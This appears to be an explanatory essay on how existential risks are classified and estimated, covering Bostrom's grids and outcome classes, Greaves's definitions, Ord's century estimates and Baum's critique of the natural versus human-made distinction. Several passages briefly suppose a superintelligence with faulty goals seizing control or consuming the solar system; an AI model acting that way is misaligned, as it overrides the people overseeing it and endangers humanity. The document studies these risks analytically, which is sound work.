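# Taxonomies of existential risk, and how indirect evidence bears on particular hazards

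## What an existential risk is and how one can be estimated

An existential risk is a risk of humanity's extinction, or of the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a good future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term this meaning in *Existential Risks* (2002). His candidates include asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered viruses, badly programmed superintelligence, and the possibility that the world is a computer simulation whose operators switch it off. These hazards have almost nothing in common physically, but they belong together because each could end or permanently cripple humanity's future, and because most have no precedent from which to estimate a frequency.

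Estimates have to come from somewhere else. One approach is to study how a single hazard (one specific source of possible disaster, such as an asteroid impact) could cause the disaster. Another is to start from general facts about humanity's situation, for instance that the species has lasted this long, or that we see no trace of other civilizations in the sky. He asked how far such facts should change the estimate for one particular hazard, but left the question largely unanswered.

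### Scope and severity

Bostrom began with ordinary dangers and sorted risks by scope, the size of the group at risk, and intensity, how badly each member would be harmed. Three levels of scope and two of intensity give six categories, and existential risks are those with the greatest scope and intensity.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
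| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

"Terminal" covers death and also harm that irreversibly cripples people, leaving them unable to live anything like the life they aspire to. For one person, a life sentence in prison is an example. "Endurable" covers any destruction that people can recover from or find ways to cope with.

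An asteroid strike that kills everyone belongs in the bottom right cell. Bostrom classifies a world war fought with conventional weapons as an endurable global risk, provided humanity eventually recovers. He calls such a war extremely horrible and notes that it could be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted groups. Because the classification depends on recovery, the same war with the same number of dead would move one cell to the right if it led to a permanent collapse.

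Eleven years later, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) revised the grid. Scope now has five steps: personal, local, global, trans-generational (numerous generations) and pan-generational (all, or almost all, future generations). Severity replaces intensity and runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic drop in quality of life. An existential risk is at least crushing and at least pan-generational. The change is partly a matter of classification, since the older grid expressed permanence entirely through the word "terminal" and the newer one expresses most of it through scope. The conventional war becomes easier to place because it is global, perhaps trans-generational, and crushing for the people it kills, but not pan-generational.

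The wording also changed. The 2002 definition covered outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", while the later version refers to *premature* extinction and to potential for *desirable* development. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains that "premature" is needed because thermodynamics makes humanity's extinction inevitable, and an extinction that came as late as physics allows would not be a catastrophe in any sense that matters to a decision. She also defends the phrase about intelligent life, since it would not in itself be a loss if *Homo sapiens* evolved into another species with the same capacity for thought and feeling. Bostrom likewise uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life in general.

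Why bring in lost potential at all, when extinction is so much easier to define? Greaves answers with cases that look about as bad. After a nuclear war, survivors might live on at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation, or a totalitarian regime might use technology to take permanent control of the world. (Bostrom's 2013 scheme has four classes of outcome, and extinction is one of them.) The difficulty is to say how much loss counts as "drastic", and here she offers a measure. Let E(V) be the expected value of the future, that is, the average value of all the ways it might go, each weighted by its probability. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

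E(V) − E(V if C) > α × (E(V) − E(V if X))

where X is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity and α is a large fraction. In words, C qualifies if it destroys most of what extinction would destroy. Greaves suggests 90% for α and adds that 50% would also be reasonable, so the boundary stays vague, which she thinks is right for a vague concept. The measure does presuppose that early extinction would be enormously bad, and some moral theories dispute that.

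### Probability as reasonable belief

Neither grid shows probability, which both papers treat as a third dimension. In 2002 Bostrom used it to mean the best current subjective estimate, since it cannot mean a frequency here. By 2013 he had defined it more strictly as the credence, or degree of belief, that an ideally reasonable observer should have on the evidence now available. In his example, if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in a cave, the cave is unsafe for you in the sense that matters to your decision, even if it is empty.

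Some scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, worried that the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, might heat the air enough to make atomic nuclei in it fuse. The energy released might set off more fusions, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, the project's scientific leader, ordered a study of the question before the test. Three of the project's scientists summarised the calculations in a 1946 report, which Inside Science quotes in *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The calculations showed that, at any temperature, the heated air would lose more energy as radiation than the reactions supplied, so a chain reaction was unlikely to sustain itself.

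Ignition was therefore as impossible in 1945 as it is today. Bostrom nonetheless counts the test as the first human-made existential risk, because people could not yet rule the disaster out. The evidence improved, but not to the point of certainty. The three scientists ended by recommending further work because their argument was complicated and its experimental basis was poor.

Greaves distinguishes three meanings of "probability" that people confuse, and the test illustrates the difference. The objective chance of ignition was zero. A given physicist's subjective credence could have been almost anything, and might have risen with a bad mood. The evidential probability, which corresponds to Bostrom's ideal observer, was whatever the evidence available at the time supported. It depends on who is assessing the risk and when, so a risk in this sense can rise or fall even when the world has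 become no more or less dangerous.

One consequence concerns very small numbers. Suppose a scientific analysis gives some catastrophe a tiny probability. Bostrom points out that the analysis may contain a hidden mistake, and that the chance of a mistake is often far larger than the number the analysis produced. The full probability is then

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed).

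Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, the chance that the analysis is badly flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The total chance is then about one in a million, a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. The weakest of the three inputs is the last, because it has to be estimated without the analysis, often from general considerations alone.

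### The direct and the indirect method

Bostrom framed the problem of estimation as one of finding humanity's chance of success, which for him meant reaching a "posthuman" world, a society of people whose technology has greatly extended their minds, bodies and lifespans. The direct method goes through the ways of failing. It takes each failure mode, examines how it could come about, gives it a probability, and subtracts the sum of these from one:

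P(success) = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ).

With three hazards at 10%, 5% and 1%, the chance of success would be 84%. (Plain addition misleads if the hazards affect one another.)

The figures are only as good as the understanding of the mechanisms behind them. Asteroid impacts are fairly well understood. He reported that a body at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once in half a million years, and that a body would probably have to be at least that large, and more likely three to ten kilometres across, to wipe out humanity. Molecular nanotechnology might one day yield bacterium-sized machines that copy themselves and consume the biosphere, but about this hazard he had mostly questions, such as how much harder it is to design a worldwide defence than to design the machines, and how long regulation could keep the technology away from malicious people. In his direct assessment, he therefore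 ranked the various hazards roughly and did not give a percentage for each.

The indirect method looks for constraints that follow from general features of the world. Bostrom finds it attractive because it does not depend on many guesses about future technology and society. He discusses four such considerations. The first is the Fermi paradox, the absence of any sign of extraterrestrial life. He infers from it that some step between an Earth-like planet and a civilisation visible across space is extremely improbable, and that this step may still lie ahead of us. The second is observation selection effects, biases that arise because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them. These effects make our survival so far less reassuring. Studying them also led to the Doomsday argument, which treats our early place among all observers as evidence that not very many will come later. The third is the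 simulation argument, which is meant to show that anyone who denies living in a simulation must accept either that humanity will almost certainly never reach the posthuman stage or that almost no posthuman civilisation contains people who run large numbers of simulated ancestors. The fourth is psychological. If films and novels shape what people find plausible, people may take dramatic futures too seriously and dull, sudden extinction not seriously enough.

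These four considerations change only what we believe about a hazard, not how dangerous it is. Greaves illustrates the difference with a dictatorship that has taken over the world and can never be removed, though its subjects don't know this. When they find out, their reasonable hopes for the future collapse, but on her preferred account the catastrophe was the takeover, and the discovery is only evidence of it. By contrast, the state of the wider system, such as whether great powers are at peace, can alter how likely a disaster really is, and the value of future generations affects how bad it would be. Bostrom treats their welfare as a factor that multiplies the harm, by an amount that depends on how far one discounts future benefits.

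After setting out both methods, Bostrom wrote that, in his subjective opinion, putting the probability of an existential disaster "lower than 25% would be misguided", and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He did not say what period this covered, so it is hard to compare with the 10–20% for the present century that he described in 2013 as fairly typical among people who had looked into the matter. The support he cites for that range is thin. An informal poll, mainly of academic experts, gave a median of 19% for human extinction by 2100, but he warns that the respondents may not represent the wider field. The Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, used an extinction probability of 0.1% a year, which compounds to 9.5% over a century. However, the review's team needed that number to calculate a discount rate and did not derive it from a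 study of hazards.

Bostrom wrote in 2002 that the indirect arguments together add important constraints to what direct study shows, but that he had no room to go into the details. A reader therefore cannot tell how much of his 25% estimate rests on nanotechnology and how much on the absence of any sign of extraterrestrial life. He left open, first, how the two kinds of evidence combine, and whether an indirect argument can change the estimate for one particular hazard or only the total.

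The other concerns his claim that the greatest risks of the next couple of centuries are human-made. He reached it directly, by going through his own lists and finding that the top entries in every class arise from human activity. Humanity's long survival seems to offer indirect support, since natural hazards have had hundreds of thousands of years to strike, but observers would find themselves on a surviving planet even if natural disasters sterilised most Earth-like ones. Working out what else those observers should expect to see requires a theory of the reference class, the set of observers from which one reasons as if one were a random member. He said no such theory existed, so whether indirect considerations lend the claim any additional support was "an open question". By 2013 he was more willing to rely on the survival record, though he conceded in a note that selection effects weaken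 it to some extent.

### What a taxonomy is for

Evidence that matters a great deal for one hazard may be irrelevant to another, so nobody can settle either question for all existential risks at once. The hazards therefore need to be sorted into types.

Classifying risks also shows which ones have been neglected. Bostrom complained in 2013 that most discussion had dealt only with extinction, and he classified outcomes partly to draw attention to existential catastrophes other than extinction. He also feared that research funding might go to relatively minor risks because established disciplines already have the methods to study them.

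The direct method can also count the same risk twice. The 2002 lists include a badly programmed superintelligence, an artificial mind far more capable than any human, both among the causes of extinction and among the causes of a future that realises only a tiny fraction of what was possible. Listing it twice is sensible, since the same mistake could lead to either outcome. But someone using the direct method who thinks there is a 10% chance of such a machine taking over with faulty goals has to divide the 10% between the two entries. Entering it in full under both would overstate the total risk by ten percentage points.

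Matching evidence to hazards requires the most care. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of human control as endpoints that may overlap but are not equivalent. They insist that evidence for one step of a pathway does not automatically support the whole pathway. For example, proof that a failure can spread across the world does not establish whether the survivors could rebuild. They write about artificial intelligence, but the same rule applies to any hazard and to indirect evidence. Humanity's survival for two hundred thousand years is some evidence about the risk from asteroids, which could have struck at any point in that time, but almost none about the risk from a virus that nobody knew how to make until recently.

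## Classification by outcome: extinction, stagnation and a badly realised future

One way to sort existential risks is by their outcome for humanity, regardless of cause. In 2002 Bostrom distinguished four such outcomes, which he called bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, partly after the last lines of T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men".

A bang is a relatively sudden disaster, caused by accident or malice, that wipes out Earth-originating intelligent life. For example, an engineered virus might stay latent for a long time and then kill everyone it had infected.

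In a crunch, human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity. This could happen if a disaster destroyed industrial technology after people had used up the most accessible coal, oil and ores. The survivors might be unable to rebuild it, although good records of their ancestors' knowledge would help.

A shriek is a posthuman world that covers only an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In Bostrom's example, an upload (a human mind transferred from a brain to a computer) makes itself more intelligent, uses that gain to improve itself further, and surpasses everyone else. If it then stops others from uploading, the posthuman world may reflect the selfish preferences of that one upload.

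In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value. Uploads and machine minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so natural selection would act on them fast. Minds that spend some resources on play or anything else unproductive would grow more slowly than minds that don't. Even if property rights held perfectly, these "hobbyists" would own a shrinking share of all resources, and otherwise they might die out. The minds that outcompeted them might not even be conscious. Bostrom suspected that only a single agent at the highest level of organisation, such as a democratic world government, could prevent this, for instance by taxing the non-hobbyists.

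He thought crunches much less likely than bangs, but gave shrieks a substantial probability.

### The 2013 revision and Ord's alternative

Bostrom's later scheme replaces posthumanity with technological maturity, meaning capabilities close to the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature.

| Class in 2013 | What happens | Subclasses | Nearest class in 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
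| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | None | Bang |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Unrecovered collapse, plateauing, recurrent collapse | Crunch |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed way | Unconsummated realization, ephemeral realization | Shriek, some whimpers |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, which later events ruin for good | None | Other whimpers |

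The later classification replaces posthumanity, which depended on what kind of beings our descendants become, with maturity, which depends on what they are able to do. A civilisation is mature if it could develop the remaining technologies quickly and easily, even if it never does. The definition of extinction also no longer depends on speed, so dying out through a decline in fertility over centuries would now fall in the same category as being killed by an asteroid or a virus.

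The newer classification divides the old "whimpers" by where the fault lies. In an ephemeral realization, humanity at first uses its mature technology well, but the arrangement is unsound from the start and must degenerate. Examples are ruinous competition between machine minds and a race to colonise space that uses up the resources the colonists were competing for. In subsequent ruination, a civilisation starts soundly but is ruined later, for example by hostile aliens. Bostrom says that in practice we need not worry about this class, because all we can do about it now is reach technological maturity in good order. Its probability still affects the value of avoiding the other three classes, which depends on how well things would go afterwards.

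Recurrent collapse is the least plausible subclass. It requires a cause that can destroy civilisation everywhere without killing everyone, and that can recur each time people rebuild, regardless of what they have learned. Even if every cycle had a 90% chance of leading to another, the chance of ten in a row would be only about 35%. A plateau is also hard to sustain over long periods, because something may eventually push humanity to maturity or collapse.

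In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) gives a simpler division, based on the kind of future a catastrophe locks in. That future may have no humans (extinction), no civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a civilisation that survives in a terrible form, with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia). This division requires no view about how far technology can go, but a pleasant society that stops advancing for ever is hard to place in it. Bostrom can call such a society a plateau. On Ord's account it might well destroy most of humanity's potential, but "dystopia" is an odd name for it.

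### Hard cases

The 2002 lists include a superintelligence with faulty goals twice, once as a bang and once as a shriek. In the bang, a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. In the shriek, a machine takes over and carries out the wrong goals. The calculating machine also carries out the wrong goals, so the two entries differ only in what is left afterwards.

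In the 2013 definitions, "humanity" covers all Earth-originating intelligent life, and a note explains "intelligent" as capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. A superintelligence could meet that description and could also be technologically mature. Read literally, then, the definitions would class its killing of every human being as a flawed realization, not an extinction. Ord's phrase "a world without humans" suggests that this would count as extinction, although Greaves reports that he too uses "humanity" in a broad sense. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a 2026 essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes the reverse case, in which the species survives but the catastrophe is hardly any smaller. It imagines a machine that takes power and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* much as we conserve giant pandas.

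If machines with no conscious experience replaced us, the future might be rich and capable but have nobody in it to enjoy the wealth. Bostrom gives this as an example of unconsummated realization. Greaves would classify the same event as an extinction, because her best definition of extinction refers to intelligent *and sentient* life. She adds that it need not be a catastrophe if the insentient machines go on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

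A nuclear war with survivors could end in three ways. The survivors might die out later, since Bostrom leaves open whether people living in Stone Age conditions would be any more resilient than other animals. They might live on without ever rebuilding, which is a crunch or an unrecovered collapse. Or they might recover, in which case the war was not an existential catastrophe. By 2013 he thought one might expect eventual recovery even from a complete collapse, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain what would prevent recovery. He suggests the loss of some critical resource, irreversible degeneration of the human gene pool, or a discovery that nobody can erase and that lets tiny groups bring down civilisation. The probability of nuclear war therefore has to be divided among these three outcomes, which depend on different facts.

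A stable world dictatorship is a crunch, or in the later terms a plateau, if it halts technology early, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. If the regime already has mature technology but chooses to realise very little of its potential, it is a shriek, or in the later terms a flawed realization. Ord would call both dystopias. His grouping is more convenient for studying dictatorship as a hazard, because the same evidence, such as evidence on whether surveillance could make a regime impossible to overthrow, bears on both versions.

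Technological arrest is the case in which we never reach posthumanity because the step proves too difficult. The 2002 classification counted this as a crunch. Under the later definition, it is stagnation if the step was feasible. If nobody could ever have managed it, the level we do reach is close to the feasible maximum, so we are technologically mature. Greaves defines a catastrophe as an event, so technological arrest may not count as one. She remarks that a failure ever to settle space is naturally a non-event, and the same seems true of a technology that never arrives.

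### Where the classes depend on values

Bostrom specified extinction and stagnation by purely descriptive criteria, so we can tell whether either has occurred once we know what happened to the population and its technology. Identifying flawed realization or subsequent ruination also requires a view about what makes a future good. He compares the concept of existential risk with that of democracy. A jar of pebbles is plainly not a democracy, but there may be borderline cases that nobody can settle without taking a stand on values. Still, almost everyone would agree that a small, miserable population in a wrecked ecosystem, with great technological powers unused, had realised its potential dismally.

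In 2002, even the category of bangs depended on an assumption about value, that being alive is not worse than not existing. If it were worse, Bostrom wrote, humanity's collective suicide should not count as an existential disaster. The 2013 definition drops this assumption and counts every premature extinction, including any that some moral theory regards as fairly benign. Under this definition, an existential catastrophe can even be beneficial if it prevents a worse one.

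This makes a difference to the probabilities. The chance of extinction is a forecast, and two people who disagree about it can look for better evidence. The chance of a flawed realization combines a forecast with a moral judgement. In the simplest treatment,

P(flawed) = the sum over outcomes of P(outcome) × P(the outcome is dismally flawed).

Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance to a future containing only unconscious machines and is 90% confident that such a future would be nearly worthless. This scenario adds 18 percentage points to the forecaster's estimate of existential risk. It adds 10 points for a colleague who makes the same forecast but is only 50% confident in the moral claim. Because the two differ only on the moral claim, discoveries about how machines will develop cannot resolve their disagreement, and neither can humanity's survival record or the lack of evidence of alien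 civilisations.

Bostrom accepts that the assessment should include moral uncertainty, but calls it an open question exactly how. He imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes. Even if everyone agreed on a choice and was certain to get it, the chosen future could seem best and still be dismally flawed, so the only risk in this example is moral. The classification also depends on whose lives count. If "desirable" means above all good for people now alive, even a smooth transition to posthumanity in eighty years might be a shriek, because it might come too late for them.

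### Objections to the definition

Bostrom's and Ord's definitions both rely heavily on the word "potential", but Greaves doubts that it has a useful meaning of its own. If it means the value of the best future still possible, almost nothing would strictly destroy it, since a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore even an extinct humanity. She also describes a dictatorship with a "narrow escape hatch", which is almost certain to last until humanity dies out but has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. The takeover would surely be a catastrophe, but it would not reduce potential in this sense, because the best possible future would be as good as before.

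Potential might instead mean how well things would go if humanity followed the best available course of action. That definition excludes too much, because permanent dictatorship is a worry precisely when we expect people not to follow the best course. The remaining option is to interpret potential as expected value, and Greaves concludes that the definition might as well refer to expected value directly. Her preferred definition compares the loss of expected value from an event with the loss from extinction, and requires the event's loss to be permanent.

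Greaves adds "permanent" to exclude another invented case. A sadist creates an astronomical number of people in this century and tortures them all their lives. The sadist then dies, the victims leave no descendants, and life returns to normal after 2200. The loss of value could equal that from extinction, but Greaves excludes the case to keep attention on realistic dangers, and admits that this is a choice about focus. Her definition is clearer than one based on potential, but it makes every class depend on a value judgement. Even extinction qualifies only if it would be a loss, though that loss could be of any size, because the definition measures other losses against it.

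Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, makes a more technical complaint about the grid of scope and severity. The paper examines a version that Bostrom and Milan Ćirković published in 2008, with rows running from personal through local and global to transgenerational. The first three rows describe how many people a risk affects at one time, while the last describes how long the effects continue. The grid therefore has no cell for a survivable mutation that one person passes down through the generations. Torres also objects that the severity category "terminal" covers disasters people survive, and that "imperceptible" is listed separately from "endurable" when it is only a mild form of it.

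Torres proposes giving space and time separate axes and using "terminal" to mean only dead or extinct. Bostrom's change from "terminal" to "crushing" in 2013 addresses one of these complaints, but his later grid still mixes space with time and keeps "imperceptible". The criticism doesn't affect the outcome classes, since they don't depend on the grid's rows. Torres had earlier wanted to reserve "existential risk" for extinction, but came to include the worst survivable outcomes because they too rule out recovery and any chance to learn from the mistake.

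*Endgame Philosophy*, the opening chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects on moral grounds that the definition sets the bar so high that it excludes genocide, mass enslavement and world war. Bostrom had written that, for humankind as a whole, even the worst past disasters were "mere ripples". The chapter criticises this as callous and also inconsistent, because those who commit genocide try to remove some ways of being human for good, which looks like a permanent constraint on humanity's potential. It cites the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who observes that Indigenous peoples have already endured the ecosystem collapse and forced relocation that others now fear from climate change.

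Bostrom's 2002 paper contains a partial reply. He wrote that calling a global risk endurable does not mean that it is acceptable or less than very serious. His classification sorts disasters by their effect on humanity's whole future, and a genocide can be among the worst things people have ever done without ending or crippling that future. The point about permanence is harder to dismiss, because a destroyed people does not come back, and whatever its descendants would have made of the future is lost. To exclude genocide from existential risks, Bostrom has to make the value judgement that this loss is not "drastic" compared with everything humanity might still achieve.

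*Beyond Existential Risk* questions whether only drastic losses should count, using a hypothetical choice about world government. In the example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its authoritarian control and the loss of diversity would make the future 5% less valuable for ever. If a future without the government is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. A person who looked only at existential risk would choose the government, the worse option, because a 5% loss is far below any threshold for "drastic".

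The essay quotes Bostrom's remark that the concept is most useful if likely futures are mostly either very good or very bad, rather than varying continuously. He also suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best course over time. The essay casts doubt on this because an immortal dictator could hold the world at almost any level of value. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post making the essay's case, replied that most lock-ins with such lasting effects would leave us with less than a tenth of the value otherwise available, and would therefore be existential catastrophes. If so, it matters little that the concept excludes smaller losses, but more of the total risk falls in the classes whose probability depends on a moral judgement.

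## Classification by origin and mechanism: natural and human-made risks

Sorting hazards by origin separates asteroids from engineered viruses, which a classification by outcome puts together because either could cause extinction. The separation is useful because humanity's past is a much better guide to the risk from asteroids than to the risk from engineered viruses.

Bostrom observed that human activity produces the leading risks in every outcome class. He ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among the bangs and nuclear war second. Resource depletion or ecological destruction ranked first among the crunches, takeover by an upload among the shrieks, and the evolutionary erosion of our values among the whimpers. He named four exceptions among the significant risks: the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in, the catch-all entries for unforeseen dangers, asteroid or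 comet impacts, and destruction by an extraterrestrial civilisation. He gave impacts a very low probability and thought hostile aliens highly unlikely in the near future.

If these exceptions are set apart from the rest, the hazards fall into four origins.

| Origin | What starts the disaster | Examples from Bostrom's lists |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | An event outside human activity | Asteroid impact, naturally occurring disease, hostile aliens |
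| Human-made (anthropogenic) | Human activity, including accidents and side effects | Nuclear war, engineered virus, badly programmed superintelligence, runaway global warming |
| Simulation-related | Something outside the simulated world | Shutdown by the operators |
| Catch-all | Nobody knows yet | "Something unforeseen", an entry in all four outcome classes |

Simulation shutdown needs its own row because neither nature as we know it nor human technology would be the direct cause, although Bostrom notes that in some versions our own activities would prompt it. The catch-all category covers hazards that nobody has yet described, whether natural or human-made, so it is defined more by our ignorance than by cause.

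Natural disease is hard to classify. Bostrom ranks it ninth of the eleven bangs but leaves it out of his exceptions. Perhaps he thought it too minor to mention, or considered it partly human-made without saying so, since his entry is mostly about travel, the food trade and crowded cities. He left supervolcanoes, solar flares and exploding stars off the list of bangs because he thought them too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster.

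Under Bostrom's 2002 definition, humanity would suffer an existential disaster (a crunch) if it never developed advanced technology. Giving up technology would therefore guarantee such a disaster, so classifying the greatest risks as human-made is not an argument for giving it up.

### Ord's estimates by origin

Ord's *The Precipice* compares natural and human-made risks in a table of his personal estimates of the chance that each hazard will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. A researcher who posts as MichaelA discusses most of the human-made entries in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*. EA Crux Project's reference page *Toby Ord* also lists the figures for engineered pandemics and for the total.

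| Source of risk, as Ord judged it in 2020 | Chance in the next century |
|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All existential risks, natural ones included | 1 in 6 |

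The human-made entries add up to about 19%, slightly more than Ord's total of one in six, or 17%. Rounding explains some of the difference, and simple addition also double-counts cases in which two catastrophes would have happened in the same century. If the risks are independent, the combined figure is about 18%. Either way, natural hazards can contribute almost nothing to the total. Ord argues separately that natural extinction risk must be very low, partly because humanity has survived it for so long.

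The classification of some hazards is debatable. Ord put "naturally" in quotation marks because he doesn't class such pandemics as natural. His "other" category covers dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, radical scientific experiments and aliens. Bostrom listed hostile aliens among his exceptions to human origin, but in his scenario humanity meets them only after spreading between galaxies, so human expansion would be part of the cause.

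These estimates are Ord's own judgements, and he warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low, which for artificial intelligence means a range of about 3% to 30%. MichaelA found even that range surprisingly narrow and thought that uncertainty about the order of magnitude may still be appropriate after a decade of study. MichaelA also questioned individual estimates, such as the one that makes environmental damage other than climate change ten times as dangerous as natural pandemics, but admitted to having no real argument against it.

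In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord described how the main risks had changed in the four years since his book. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, for two reasons. Emissions were heading for a level between the lower two of the four standard scenarios, partly because people had acted to reduce them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had also narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity, the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Ord points out that lower emissions reduced the danger itself, whereas the narrower range is only evidence that extreme warming had been less likely all along. A reply in the forum discussion of the piece, apparently by Ord, was more cautious. It mentioned a continuing stretch of unprecedented heat and suggested that "mixed" might be a better summary.

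He thought nuclear risk had increased. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in two years. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had also pulled out of the field. The prospect of larger arsenals bears directly on his 2020 figure, because one reason he hadn't set it higher was that he knew of no scientific pathway from all-out war with the arsenals of the time to extinction.

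Pandemic risk rose in some ways and fell in others. Covid-19 exposed weak institutions but also showed that several vaccines could be ready within a year, when experts had expected at least a couple of years. Artificial intelligence threatened to let more people make a dangerous pathogen. Ord gave no new odds for climate change, nuclear war or pandemics.

He observed that the leading AI systems were now language models, which are not inherently agents, so the scenario he had focused on in the book did not directly apply. He expected people to build powerful agents out of these models, as developers have since done. He also thought that competition between the world's largest companies had made the race to build advanced systems more dangerous.

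### Cases on the boundary

A natural risk is one that human activity does not trigger. Some risks are easy to classify this way, but the definition can leave out most of what determines how bad the disaster would be.

How often outbreaks with seemingly natural triggers start depends partly on human activity, and how far they spread depends on it even more. For example, a virus might pass from a wild animal to a farmer, and airliners might then carry it around the world. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, notes that a larger human population has more points of contact with wildlife, and that viruses can also jump to people in factory farms. An equally deadly virus in early human history might have killed one isolated group and left no clear archaeological trace. But modern medicine reduces the risk, so the net effect of civilisation isn't obvious.

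If a virus escapes from a laboratory and causes a pandemic, the risk is human-made, since the category includes accidents. But it can be hard to establish where a virus came from. Ord wrote in 2024 that credible investigations of the origin of Covid-19 were about evenly split over whether it came from a laboratory. Doctors can treat patients without knowing the origin, but anyone trying to prevent the next pandemic needs to know it. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) points out that a pandemic that began because governments underinvested in monitoring animal disease calls for different policies from one that began with a laboratory accident.

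A volcanic winter has a natural trigger. A very large eruption sends sulphur gas into the stratosphere, where it forms droplets that dim sunlight for months or years. Temperatures and rainfall drop, and harvests may fail. But whether this becomes a global famine depends on how people respond and how fragile the food system already was.

A space mission that can push a dangerous asteroid away from the Earth might also push a harmless one towards it. The resulting impact would be human-made, but physically the same as a natural one. Baum considers this unlikely because anyone who wanted to cause harm on Earth would have easier ways to do it. The opposite case, in which people could deflect an asteroid but fail to, may matter more. The trigger would still be natural, but a complete explanation of the disaster would have to include the human failure to prevent it.

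### Baum's case for dropping the distinction

Baum suggests that it may help to abandon the distinction between natural and human-made risks. (He writes of "global catastrophic" risks, meaning those that would greatly reduce the long-term value of human civilisation, and treats any difference from existential risk as unimportant for his argument.) He first points out that humans are part of nature and obey the same physical laws as everything else. That alone proves little, because he grants that one can still roughly separate hazards that people produce from those they don't. His case rests mostly on a survey of individual natural hazards, which finds that human activity plays a part in nearly all of them.

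Solar storms are his clearest example. In 1859 a solar storm disrupted telegraph systems, and estimates of how often storms of that size occur range from once in 100 years to once in 500. For most of human history they would have done practically no harm. They are a greater risk today because people have built power networks, pipelines and satellites that they could damage, not because the Sun has become more dangerous. Studies put the potential economic losses as high as trillions of dollars.

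Natural events can also set off human-made disasters. In 1967 a solar storm interfered with an American missile-warning system in Alaska, and US forces suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming the radar ahead of an attack. A small asteroid can explode with the force of a nuclear weapon, and Baum reports seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an asteroid collision led to some kind of military reaction. If a government mistook such an explosion for an attack and retaliated, it would make little sense to classify the resulting war as either natural or human-made.

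He describes a similar interaction with stratospheric geoengineering, a proposal to cool the planet by injecting particles into the upper atmosphere. If a pandemic or a solar storm stopped the injections, temperatures would rise rapidly, and the survivors would face a second catastrophe. Even moderate volcanic eruptions could cause worldwide disruption if they happened near the Strait of Malacca, a major shipping route, or in Taiwan, which manufactures many of the world's semiconductors.

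The only exception he finds is a nearby stellar explosion, such as a supernova or a gamma-ray burst. Present-day civilisation could do nothing to survive one, so human activity makes no difference. He cites an estimate of three in a billion per year for explosions that threaten the Earth.

Baum concludes that calling a risk natural can lead people to overlook its human side and to dismiss it because humanity has survived for so long. He also concludes that many protective measures, such as hardening infrastructure or making regions more self-sufficient, help against both natural and human-made hazards.

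His examples show that a disaster with a natural trigger isn't necessarily a natural disaster, but not that such disasters are probable. He says his conclusions about the size of the risks are tentative, and several of his scenarios depend on a long chain of events to which nobody has assigned probabilities. For example, a solar storm would have to cause a false alarm, the alarm would have to cause a war, and the war would have to do permanent damage.

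There is also a good reason to keep track of the trigger, because its frequency can often be estimated separately from its consequences:

P(catastrophe) = P(trigger) × P(catastrophe if the trigger occurs).

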